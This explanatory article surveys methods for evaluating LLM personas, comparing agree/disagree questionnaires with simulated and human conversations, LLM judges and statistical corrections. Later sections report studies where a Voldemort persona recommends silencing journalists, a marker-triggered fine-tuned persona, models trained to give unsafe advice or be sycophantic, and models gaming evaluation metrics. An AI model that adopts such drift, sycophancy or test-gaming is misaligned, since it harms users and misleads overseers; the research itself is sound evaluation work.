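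The selection of exchanges probably widened this gap. The researchers removed very short replies and every exchange in which another model, Qwen-max, was more than 50% confident of the right speaker. This left 28,565 of over 110,000 exchanges. The test was therefore limited to exchanges that were hard for a language model, but the researchers did not remove those that were hard for people. The volunteers answered a separate sample of exchanges that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. These models are also more than a year old, so 68.8% is a poor guide to how well today's judges would do on ordinary conversations.

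In one exchange, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the other speaker answers Harry by name. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly favored Hermione as that speaker, giving her a 75% chance and Ron 10%, partly because the reply seemed too measured for Ron. A judge that relies on manner in this way might mark down the reserved woman for singing karaoke, even though her description mentions karaoke.

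Taking a majority vote over several answers from the same model barely helped, which suggests the model kept making the same mistakes. Worked examples helped a little, and models trained to reason generally did better. Training on role-play worsened both models for which Zhou and colleagues could make the comparison.

Newer judge models can agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, especially on obvious failures. In *RoleFUZZER* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with human raters on 76.1% of judgements about whether a model had departed from its assigned role, and on 90.7% for clear breaches. Agreement between humans was similar.

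Agreement between LLM and human scores varies more when they rate how well a model plays a character. The correlation was 0.561 in *From Memory to Behavior* (2026), where models imitated social media influencers. *PersonaArena* (2026) had several judges debate their scores and reached 0.683, but one of those judges reached 0.669 alone. *PERSONA* (2026) reports an average of 0.91 for traits that researchers had steered. It compared the judge with the combined ratings of three experts, which are steadier than one person's, and steering may have made differences in the traits easier to see.

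### Users who are too easy to talk to

A cooperative simulated user can hide a trait. An irritable persona may never lose its temper with someone who accepts every answer. If a reserved persona turns down a colleague and he replies "No problem!", the conversation doesn't show whether it would keep refusing if he pressed.

A simulated user can also influence the traits a model shows. Models tend to match the other speaker's style, so the same model may be warm with a user who writes long, polite messages and curt with one who writes brusquely. If all the simulated users sound alike, a model that adapts to people will be hard to tell from one that doesn't.

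*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions write predictable, cooperative and well-structured messages when they play users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how simulated users differ from people by having 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service problems to the same AI agent.

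| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Problems the agent solved | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |

The simulated users tended to give all the relevant details at once and rarely got angry, which made the agent's job easier. They also rated the agent generously, with GPT-5.1 scoring its human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale's length. The human participants were also playing customers, so someone who has really lost a parcel may be harder to deal with than this study suggests.

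Simulated users are hard to make realistic. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. In a small trial, the researchers used their findings to write a more human persona for GPT-5-mini, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, although some of its habits became more human.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people, whereas *SimulatorArena* (2025) considers them an effective, low-cost substitute. These conclusions can be compatible, because a simulated user that makes every model look better may still rank the models correctly. In *EIBench*, the rankings from two simulators correlated at 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking by people, which is fairly encouraging. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people.

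### How much each choice changes the score

Gong and colleagues built their benchmark, EYT-Bench, so they could change the simulated users' personas, the judge and the weight of each turn separately. The table shows how each change affected the models' empathy scores, which run from 0 to 100.

| What changed | Change in empathy score |
|---|---|
| Source of the personas | Down 1.1 to 8.8 points, depending on the model family |
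| Judge | Down 11.2 points on average, but from −61 to +31 for individual results |
| Weight of the first two turns | 0.2 to 2.9 points between the lowest and highest weights |

One set of personas consisted of structured profiles listing details such as age and occupation, and the other of paragraphs distilled from people's long conversations with chatbots. The choice of personas affected scores more on a test of whether models could identify what the user wanted but hadn't said. GPT-5.5 and the DeepSeek-V4 models scored 49% with the structured profiles, but with the paragraphs GPT-5.5 scored 48% and the DeepSeek models 75%.

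With structured profiles, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's empathy score by 61 points and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's by almost 10, although the two models had nearly equal scores in the main results. These shifts don't fit Gong and colleagues' interpretation that changing the judge generally lowers scores but leaves the ranking intact. The comparison used only 46 conversations, about four for each combination of model and persona set, which is too few to establish the size of the shifts or to show that the ranking stays the same.

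Another weakness of the main results is that Gemini 3.1 Pro played the user and judged the conversations while also being one of the models tested, although the design was supposed to keep these roles apart. The weighting of turns is a much smaller concern, because changing it made a few nearly tied models swap places.

### Why people disagree, and what averaging does

Human raters disagree partly because the same behavior can have more than one reasonable interpretation. When a reserved woman says she'd rather keep a karaoke evening small, one rater may hear reserve, another rudeness, and a third loyalty to her friends.

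*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which four people read model replies without knowing which of two opposite traits the prompt had asked for. Even among replies that an LLM judge had accepted as clear examples, the people's most common answer matched the intended trait for only 79%, was undecided for 15% and named the opposite trait for 6%.

Averaging several raters helps because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If the ratings of any two people correlate at $r$, the reliability of the average of $k$ people is

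$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

If the correlation between individual raters is $r = 0.3$, averaging three raters' scores gives a reliability of 0.56, and averaging ten gives 0.81. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found that users' ratings of models reflected the users' expectations more than the models' performance. Ten raters who have all heard that a chatbot is unusually warm will agree more closely without being more accurate, so testers should hide the model's name and assigned persona from them.

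Averaging also works for LLM judges, provided the judges are different. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 models scored 977 essays three times each. Real differences between essays on the same subject accounted for 56.7% of the variance. Differences in the judges' severity accounted for 16.7%, which doesn't affect the ranking if the same judges score every essay. Another 14.3% came from individual judges favoring or marking down particular essays, which does affect the ranking. If most of the remaining variance is random noise between readings, a single reading by one judge has a reliability of about 0.72. Averaging three readings by that judge raises it to 0.77, while averaging one reading from each of three judges raises it to 0.88.

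The sources of variation in scores may differ between conversations and essays, and different judges can still share a bias. Shared bias is one possible reason why, in the study by Contreras, models' self-reports matched LLM judges' ratings better than human ratings on some traits.

### The price of a precise score

Messages from the same conversation also provide less information than the same number of independent messages. If labels within a five-turn conversation correlate at 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, meaning the variance of the estimate is 2.2 times as large. For a behaviour that appears in half of the 4,800 messages Ibrahim and colleagues collected from each model, this raises the margin of error from 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points.

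Longer conversations make the average score only slightly more precise. With the same correlation of 0.3, a five-turn conversation is worth about 2.3 independent messages, a ten-turn one 2.7 and a hundred-turn one 3.3, close to the limit of $1/0.3$. A tester who wants a precise average therefore does better to start new conversations than to extend old ones. The correlation helps, however, when the tester is measuring persona drift. Comparing the first and fifth turns of the same conversations gives an estimate of the change with 30% lower variance than comparing turns from separate conversations, because whatever is peculiar to each conversation cancels out.

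The number of model calls depends mostly on how the replies are judged. For each model, Ibrahim and colleagues needed 4,800 replies and 3,840 follow-up messages from the simulated user, and their judges then produced 561,600 labels. At one call per label, the total is about 570,000 calls, 95 times as many as one pass through 6,000 agree/disagree statements. If a single judge labelled all the behaviours in a message at once, the total would be 13,440 calls, a little over twice as many as the agree/disagree pass. But this would remove the repeated labels and the second and third judges, which were meant to reduce error.

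Agree/disagree tests can also be large. Plastic Labs' ranking method needs each steered system to answer every persona's statements, so 100 personas require about 600,000 answers. But each of those answers is one word, whereas a conversation takes more computation as it continues. If a model reprocesses the whole conversation for each reply, it has processed $n^2$ messages in total by its $n$th reply, which is 25 for five turns and 100 for ten. Systems that store earlier computations can avoid much of this repetition.

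Using people instead of simulated users would be slower and more expensive. At the $2.20 per conversation in the study by Zou and colleagues, 960 conversations would cost about $2,100 for each model.

### When more conversations help

The best reply to these objections is that more data reduces random error but doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the score from one conversation correlates at only 0.3 with a model's general conduct, because conversations differ at random. The average score from 50 independent conversations would correlate at about 0.91. A questionnaire that gives the same score every time but correlates at 0.2 with conduct would still correlate at 0.2 after 50 repetitions.

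This reply fails when the judge or the simulated user makes the same kind of error every time. If $b$ is that systematic error, $\sigma^2$ the random variance of one conversation's score and $n$ the number of independent conversations, the expected squared error of the average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Running more conversations reduces random error but not systematic error. Systematic error cancels out when a tester compares two models only if it shifts both scores by the same amount.

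A consistent judge can still have a large systematic error. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, the judges scored 0.945 for keeping a verdict when it should have stayed the same, but only 0.319 for responding when the substance had changed. Simulated users can also cause systematic error. In the customer-service study, the agent solved 77.8% of 165 problems with the most accommodating simulated users, with a margin of error of about six points. A hundred times as many such conversations would cut the margin to 0.6 points, but the result would still be about 14 points higher than the agent's success rate with people.

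## How designers choose and combine the two methods

Whether an error of 14 points matters depends on what the designer wants to know. A developer who tests a model at intervals during training wants to see whether it is moving closer to its persona. If the error is the same for every version, it cancels out when the developer compares them. Random noise is a bigger problem for this developer because it can hide a change of two or three points. An error that grows during training is also a bigger problem, and this can happen if the model learns to give answers that score well on the test.

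Someone comparing products can also accept an error that is the same for all of them, but not a judge that is more lenient towards one company's models. For a claim that a model adapts to its user, the exact score matters less than how the model got it, because a model can also score high by stereotyping the user. Predicting conduct in use is the most demanding purpose. The designer needs the actual rate at which something happens, so a 14-point error makes the answer wrong. Rare failures also take large samples to rule out. A model with no failures in 300 independent conversations could still have a failure rate of 1%.

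### Coverage and precision

Psychologists call a related choice the bandwidth-fidelity dilemma, after work by Cronbach and Gleser in 1957. Salgado (2017), in *Bandwidth-Fidelity Dilemma*, summarizes their argument that a broad measure, such as a general personality factor, predicts broad outcomes like overall job performance moderately well, but the best predictions require a narrow measure that closely matches a narrow outcome. Ones and Viswesvaran (1996), in *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection*, questioned the common assumption that narrow measures are always preferable and said the choice depends on the outcome of interest. This fits the finding by Kocielnik and colleagues that questions about a specific behaviour predicted it better than Big Five items did.

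Under a fixed budget, covering more ground means measuring each part of it less precisely. Suppose a designer can afford 600 conversations, each of which passes or fails. The variance of the average pass rate over $k$ personas with $m$ conversations each is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{km}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the personas' true pass rates and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between conversations with the same persona. If the true rates average 80% and have a standard deviation of 15 points, 20 conversations with each of 30 personas give the average a margin of error of about 6 points. Two conversations with each of 300 personas give about 3.4.

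Holding two conversations with each of many personas is clearly better for estimating an overall score, but two conversations give almost no information about any one persona. Even 20 leave a margin of error of about 17 points. A designer who needs both an overall score and results for individual personas could use the cheaper agree/disagree test to cover many personas and hold conversations with only a few.

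### Formats between a yes-or-no answer and a conversation

A designer can also use a format between one-word answers and full conversations, such as a situational judgement item, which describes a scene and asks the model to choose what to do next. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) started with 20 expert-written scenes from police work. Each had six reasonable responses, one for each trait in HEXACO, a model of personality similar to the Big Five that adds honesty–humility. A language model produced variants of the scenes and rewrote responses that seemed to fit more than one trait. Most of the results come from one small model, Gemma-3-4B, playing invented police officers.

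Trait scores from the scenes correlated at only 0.25 to 0.35 with scores from the HEXACO questionnaire, but they predicted results on other benchmarks better. Agreeableness measured by the scenes correlated at 0.70 with a test of emotional understanding, compared with 0.51 for the questionnaire. The format adds context and is still easy to score, but it leaves out everything after the first decision. A model may also find it easier to recognize what an item tests when each response fits exactly one trait. The scene explained 38.9% of the variation in choices and the persona's average effect only 3.8%, so scores from a test with few scenes would depend mostly on which scenes it used.

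A model can also explain its reasoning before choosing. TRAIT, an existing benchmark, describes a user's situation and offers several pieces of advice that reflect different levels of a trait. Its official method compares the probabilities the model gives to the options. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, objected that these probabilities can't show how a model would respond, so they had it reason in writing and then pick an option. They reported the share of high-trait choices and the share of replies that were coherent and contained a usable choice. Both figures are necessary because strong steering could raise the first from 50% to 90% while damaging the model so badly that only 20 replies in 100 are usable, 18 of them high-trait.

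*PTCBENCH* (2026) keeps the personality questionnaire but has the model take it once, then again while imagining itself in a particular place and going through a particular event. This easily separates the persona's starting scores from the effect of the situation, but the answers are still self-descriptions. The second prompt also includes the earlier scores and mentions that the situation might influence the model. A model could produce a believable mixture of stability and change just by following those hints.

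Open interview questions let the model answer in its own words, and a rater then converts the answers into trait scores. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LMLPA*, adapted a Big Five inventory in this way after finding that reversing the order of its answer options changed many of the answers (weighted kappa was only 0.401). They used GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, so the results are dated. Open questions remove the effect of option order and preserve the wording of the reply, which can be evidence of a trait. But the rater introduces errors, and a question about the model's own style still reveals what the test is about.

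To test whether a model adapts to a user, the designer has to give it some history of that user. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* makes it possible to give the model a long record of earlier conversations and ask it to choose the reply that suits the user. The test then includes the user's changes of mind, but it doesn't show that the model could write the right reply itself. The designer should also run the test without the history. If a model picks the right one of four replies 65% of the time with the history and 60% without it, the history has added only 5 points, even though 65% is far above the 25% expected from guessing.

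The user's next message is harder to predict by elimination. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to draft a reply, predict in words how the user would respond, and revise the draft if the prediction was unfavourable. They scored the predictions out of 100, using F1 on the words shared with the user's actual messages.

| Task | Trained to predict the user | Same system without that training |
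|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.7 | 14.0 |
| Coding | 43.8 | 12.8 |
| Writing | 35.8 | 15.8 |

The prediction training also improved the assistant's results on all three tasks, so the predictions were useful. But the user was another language model, and some of the gain may come from learning its habitual phrases. Word-overlap scores are also low for predictions that express the right meaning in different words. The study measured collaboration, not personality. A personality version would compare predictions for this user with predictions for an average one, because some replies, such as thanking the assistant, are easy to predict for any user.

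Designers can measure some features of text without a judge or a prediction. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and used fixed formulas to score reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each text becomes a point in a space with one dimension per feature. They then divided the model's error into two parts:

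$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{error along the requested direction}}{\text{distance requested}}$$

$$\text{side effects} = \frac{\text{movement at right angles to the request}}{\text{distance moved}}$$

Suppose a user asks a model to make a text more formal by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model raises formality by 0.3 but also raises reading difficulty by 0.3. Its miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and its side effects are 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71. Llama 3.3 70B performed roughly like this in the study, with a median of 0.718 for side effects. Larger models were better calibrated but had almost as many side effects.

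Simple formulas suit some parts of a persona. A designer could count exclamation marks, questions and words to see whether an instruction to be reserved makes a model quieter, and use other measures to see whether its writing also becomes harder to read. But the most important part is whether the model seems reserved or cold, and the designer still needs a rater to judge that because no simple formula can tell the two apart.

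### When a cheap test can stand in for conversations

A cheap test can reduce the number of conversations a designer needs even if its scores are badly biased. The designer runs it on every persona, holds conversations with a random sample of them, and uses the sample to correct the cheap scores. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces this idea to survey sampling in the 1970s. Its current form in machine learning is prediction-powered inference. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets it out, the estimate amounts to

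$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Z} + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{g}_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\bar{Z}$ is the average conversation score in the sample, $\bar{g}_{\text{sample}}$ is the average cheap score of the same personas, and $\bar{g}_{\text{rest}}$ is the average cheap score of the others. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the cheap scores count.

Suppose 50 personas average 60% in conversation and 92% on the agree/disagree test, and the other 1,000 average 90% on the agree/disagree test. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is $60 + 0.5 \times (90 - 92) = 59\%$. The agree/disagree scores are about 30 points too high, but this doesn't affect the estimate because it uses only the difference between the test's two averages.

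The saving depends on the correlation $r$ between the two scores. With $n$ conversations, $N$ additional cheap scores and the best value of $\lambda$, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - r^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the conversation scores. When $N$ is very large, the cheap test removes a share $r^2$ of the variance and can't remove more. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of costly measurements that would give the same precision by themselves.

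| Correlation | Largest cut in variance | What 100 conversations are worth | Reduction in margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 104 | 2% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 119 | 8% |
| 0.71 | 50% | about 200 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 526 | 56% |

The highest correlation Contreras found between self-reports and human ratings was 0.40, for verbosity. A correlation of that size would spare a designer only 19 additional conversations. The average correlation, 0.09, would reduce the variance by less than 1%.

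In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) ran into this limit when they combined automatic scores with human ratings of summaries and answers to questions, which saved only 7–13% of the cost. They also proved that no unbiased method could do better with the same scores and ratings. That proof still holds, although the systems they tested are obsolete.

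A designer has to calculate $r$ across the right units. In their data, one automatic score tracked people's ratings well across system averages, but its correlation with the ratings of individual answers from one system was only 0.31. Someone who wants the average fidelity of one model over many personas needs the correlation across personas within that model, and a high correlation across models can't substitute for it.

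Noise in the ratings also limits the saving. When people rated the overall quality of summaries, their disagreement contributed as much variance as real differences between the summaries. Even an automatic score that perfectly predicted the average opinion of a very large number of raters would have had an $r^2$ of only 0.5 with individual ratings. When each summary was instead scored by how much people had to edit it to make it acceptable, the limit rose to about 0.74. Giving raters a clearer task can therefore save more than improving the cheap test.

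Self-ratings are cheap, but they can still cost more than they save. In the study of 500 chatbots by Zou and colleagues, self-ratings of agreeableness had the highest correlation with people's ratings, at 0.58. Suppose a designer collects self-ratings from all 500 chatbots but has people talk with only 100. Combining the two would give about the same precision as 137 conversations. At the study's prices, that saves about \$80, and the self-ratings cost \$37. Collecting 10,000 self-ratings would cost about \$750 and save only about \$110. If the correlation were 0.20, the original 500 would save only about \$7, less than the \$37 they cost.

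Once $\lambda$ is well chosen, rescaling the agree/disagree scores won't help. Emmenegger (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, proved that further gains are then possible only if the relationship between the two scores isn't a straight line. The relationship may be nonlinear in persona tests. A model that fails simple statements about a character may be very likely to fail in conversation, while among models that pass, the exact score could be a poor predictor of how they do in conversation. A designer could then replace each agree/disagree score with the average conversation score of the models that received it. However, estimating those averages takes data, and with only a few dozen conversations even the ordinary margins of error are less reliable.

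Agree/disagree scores can replace conversational evaluation without correction only while the relationship between the two stays the same, and training can change that relationship. Chaganty and colleagues describe summarization systems that developers tuned until their output scored as well as human-written summaries on an automatic metric, although people's ratings had hardly improved. A developer who trains a model on agree/disagree statements should likewise expect its scores to change with little change in its conversations. Evaluating new conversations at regular intervals would show whether the two measures still correlate as they did before.

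### A test of personality adaptation

A test of adaptation needs controls, because even a precise estimate can be measuring pattern matching. For example, a model might receive a profile of a reserved woman who loves karaoke, made up of things she has said and chosen, mostly about parties and evenings out. The designer wants to know whether the model has learned something about her that it can use in other situations.

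The test requests should cover topics absent from the profile, such as a refund, a disagreement with a neighbour or a choice between two jobs, and should not mention reserve. The designer needs her own answers to these requests, or a rater who knows her well enough to judge whether a reply suits her.

Next, the designer gives the model the profile of an outgoing woman who hates karaoke, then sends the same requests. If the replies barely change, the model was ignoring the profile. But opposites are easy to tell apart, so a large difference could come entirely from the model's general idea of a reserved person. A third run therefore uses the profile of another reserved woman with different tastes. If that profile works as well as the original woman's, the model has adapted to a type of person rather than to her in particular.

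The requests should come in a separate session containing only what the product would remember about the user. Otherwise the model can imitate earlier sentences still in its context. Questions about the model's own personality should go in another separate session, because Kocielnik and colleagues found that answering them can change what a model does next.

Finally, the designer needs a baseline that matches text and does nothing else. For agree/disagree statements, it finds the example most similar in wording and copies the answer:

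$$\hat{y}(x) = y_j, \qquad j = \arg\max_i \ \text{sim}(x, x_i)$$

Here $x$ is the new statement, $x_i$ is an example from the profile with answer $y_i$, and sim is the similarity of their embeddings. When the test offers several replies, the baseline picks the one most similar to what she has written before. If a model can't beat this baseline, its score isn't evidence that it does more than match text.

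Suppose the test has 200 requests with several replies each, and these are the invented results:

| Source of the answers | Share that suit her |
|---|---|
| Model with her profile | 82% |
| Model with another reserved woman's profile | 74% |
| Text-similarity baseline with her profile | 70% |
| Model with the opposite profile | 31% |

A company could truthfully advertise that the right profile beats the opposite one by 51 points, but 43 of those points come from knowing that she is reserved and only eight from knowing anything else about her. This eight-point personal effect is small but probably real, because its margin of error is about six points if the two reserved women's profiles lead to different results on a fifth of the requests.

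### How deep a persona goes and how far it spreads

Two studies from 2026 measured how personas carry over from one kind of behaviour to another. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared depth, meaning how firmly a model identifies as a persona, with value drift, meaning how far its conduct moves towards harm. Both are scored from 0 to 1. The researchers used four methods to give GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

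| How the model received the persona | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that takes effect only with a marker in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort, so all four would have passed a screen that only checked who the model said it was. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its prompt refused, while the one with the system prompt recommended turning the public against them. Small changes to an instruction also affected drift. With just "You are Lord Voldemort", depth was still 0.85 but drift fell to 0.18. Four wordings that also told the model to stay in character gave drift between 0.56 and 0.66.

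The same study shows how easily a tester can lead a model to the expected answer. On one measure, the marker-based version scored 0.80 with a leading question and 0.00 with an open one. Berczi and colleagues switched to open questions for their main results, and a test of adaptation should also use them.

The experiments produced many cases of deep identification with little drift, but this doesn't show that those personas had no effect on the model's behavior. Five of the six parts of the drift score concern refusals and harmful values, so the harmless control persona, Curie, scored near zero however deeply the model adopted it. If playing Curie made the model more patient or more exact, the score wouldn't reflect that. Most results also rest on only eight samples per question. The system prompt's lead over fine-tuning may not hold under attack, because a reader of the post pointed to earlier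 work in which training did much better than prompting on adversarial questions. That lead doesn't hold for every model either, since the same kind of prompt produced a depth of 0.96 in Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.35 in Claude Haiku 4.5.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied transfer between topics. They fine-tuned five open models with up to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic on one topic, then measured the same behaviour on others. For each pair of topics, the rates from different models and training settings fell close to one line:

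$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which converts a rate into the corresponding point on a normal curve and so stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. For example, if the line had $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$ (invented values), a model that shows the behaviour in 50% of replies on the trained topic would show it in about 31% on the new one, and one that shows it in 90% would show it in about 61%.

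Once a developer has fitted the line, a single measurement on the trained topic predicts the rate elsewhere, which could be very useful for tracking a training run. When the researchers tested the line on a model they had left out of the fit, it predicted sycophancy well (median $R^2$ of 0.94) and unsafe advice less well (0.67). There were exceptions, such as one pair of topics for which the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

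How far a behaviour spreads to new topics also depends on how the model was trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only three late layers of a model, unsafe advice spread less to new topics than when they updated three early ones, even when its rate on the trained topic was the same. Two models can therefore score the same on the trained topic and behave differently on others. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they updated. Both are undesirable behaviours produced by fine-tuning and scored by an LLM judge, so a reserved persona set up by a prompt may not spread in the same way. A designer can still use the method by measuring the persona on two topics across several versions of a model and checking whether the rate on one predicts the rate on the other.

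Unsafe advice also seems to complicate a pattern that Berczi and colleagues reported. None of their models showed high drift with little identification, and they took this to mean that a model's conduct doesn't change unless it adopts the identity. But they only tested personas with names. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to give bad advice without giving them a character to identify with, and those models would probably show that combination.

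### One persona in two stages

A two-stage design uses a quick screen to choose what to examine, then conversations to see how the model behaves. For the reserved woman, the screen could have 60 questions, each pairing something she would say with an equally flattering statement that she wouldn't. A few should be about karaoke. The model answers each question in a new session and needs at least 48 correct answers to pass. A model that guesses has practically no chance of passing, while one with a true accuracy of 85% fails about one time in ten.

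The conversations then take place in new sessions, with raters who don't know the screen result. They might include a colleague who presses her to come to a party, a refund complaint, an evening at a karaoke bar, and an invitation that arrives after several turns about a spreadsheet. Each scenario needs several runs, and the designer should fix the pass mark in advance. The two results can combine in four ways:

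| Screen | Conversations | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The model knows the character and can play her in these scenarios | The wrong person's profile, to rule out a stereotype |
| Pass | Fail | It can describe her but doesn't act like her | Whether the scenarios gave her reserve a chance to show |
| Fail | Pass | The screen is probably at fault | Refusals, a preference for the first option, and a stereotyped answer key |
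| Fail | Fail | The model hasn't taken on the persona | Whether a simpler persona passes, to confirm that both tests work |

Judging by the chatbots in the study by Zou and colleagues, the most common result will be a model that passes the agree/disagree screen but fails in conversation. The designer can narrow down the cause by testing the model in a situation that more obviously calls for the trait. If a model playing a reserved character is reserved when someone pushes her to attend a party but gushes over a refund, it has tied the trait to a topic. If it gushes in both situations, a longer description of the character's tastes is unlikely to help, and the designer should work on the character's manner.

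A draft of a persona can also fail the agree/disagree screen and still work in conversation. The model might refuse half the statements on the grounds that an AI doesn't attend parties, yet play the woman convincingly when somebody talks to her. Many designers would miss this because they would stop after a failed screen. A designer with many drafts to test should therefore also hold conversations with a random sample of the failures. Suppose 120 of 200 drafts pass the screen. The designer talks to 40 of those and finds 24 good ones, then talks to 20 of the 80 failures and finds three. Scaled up, that is about 72 good drafts among the passes and 12 among the failures. Without the second sample, the designer wouldn't know that the screen rejects about one good draft in seven.

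### The case for using only one method

Binary tests can be enough when the product's job is to answer questions. If a company uses a model to predict how people will respond to a survey, the share of answers that match real people's is close to what the company wants to know, and a conversation would only add a judge's errors. Binary tests are also good for detecting sudden changes between versions of a model, because an unexpected jump is a reason to investigate even if nobody knows what the score means for the model's behavior. The case for using binary tests alone weakens once developers train on the statements or quote the score as proof of personality.

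One reason to drop agree/disagree tests is that they save few conversations. A test that correlates at 0.40 with human ratings saves at most 16% of them, and most measured correlations are lower. The tests also take time to write, filter and balance, and a good score may reassure people who should be worried. Conversations needn't take many more model calls if a single judge labels everything in each message at once. A small team that wants to know how its chatbot treats customers could reasonably rely entirely on conversations, some of them with real people.

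A team that skips the agree/disagree screen would lose help in explaining failures. When a persona fails in conversation, the screen can suggest whether the model misunderstood the character or understood it but behaved differently, and these problems need different remedies. The screen is only sixty short questions, and the team can still run it after the conversations have gone wrong.
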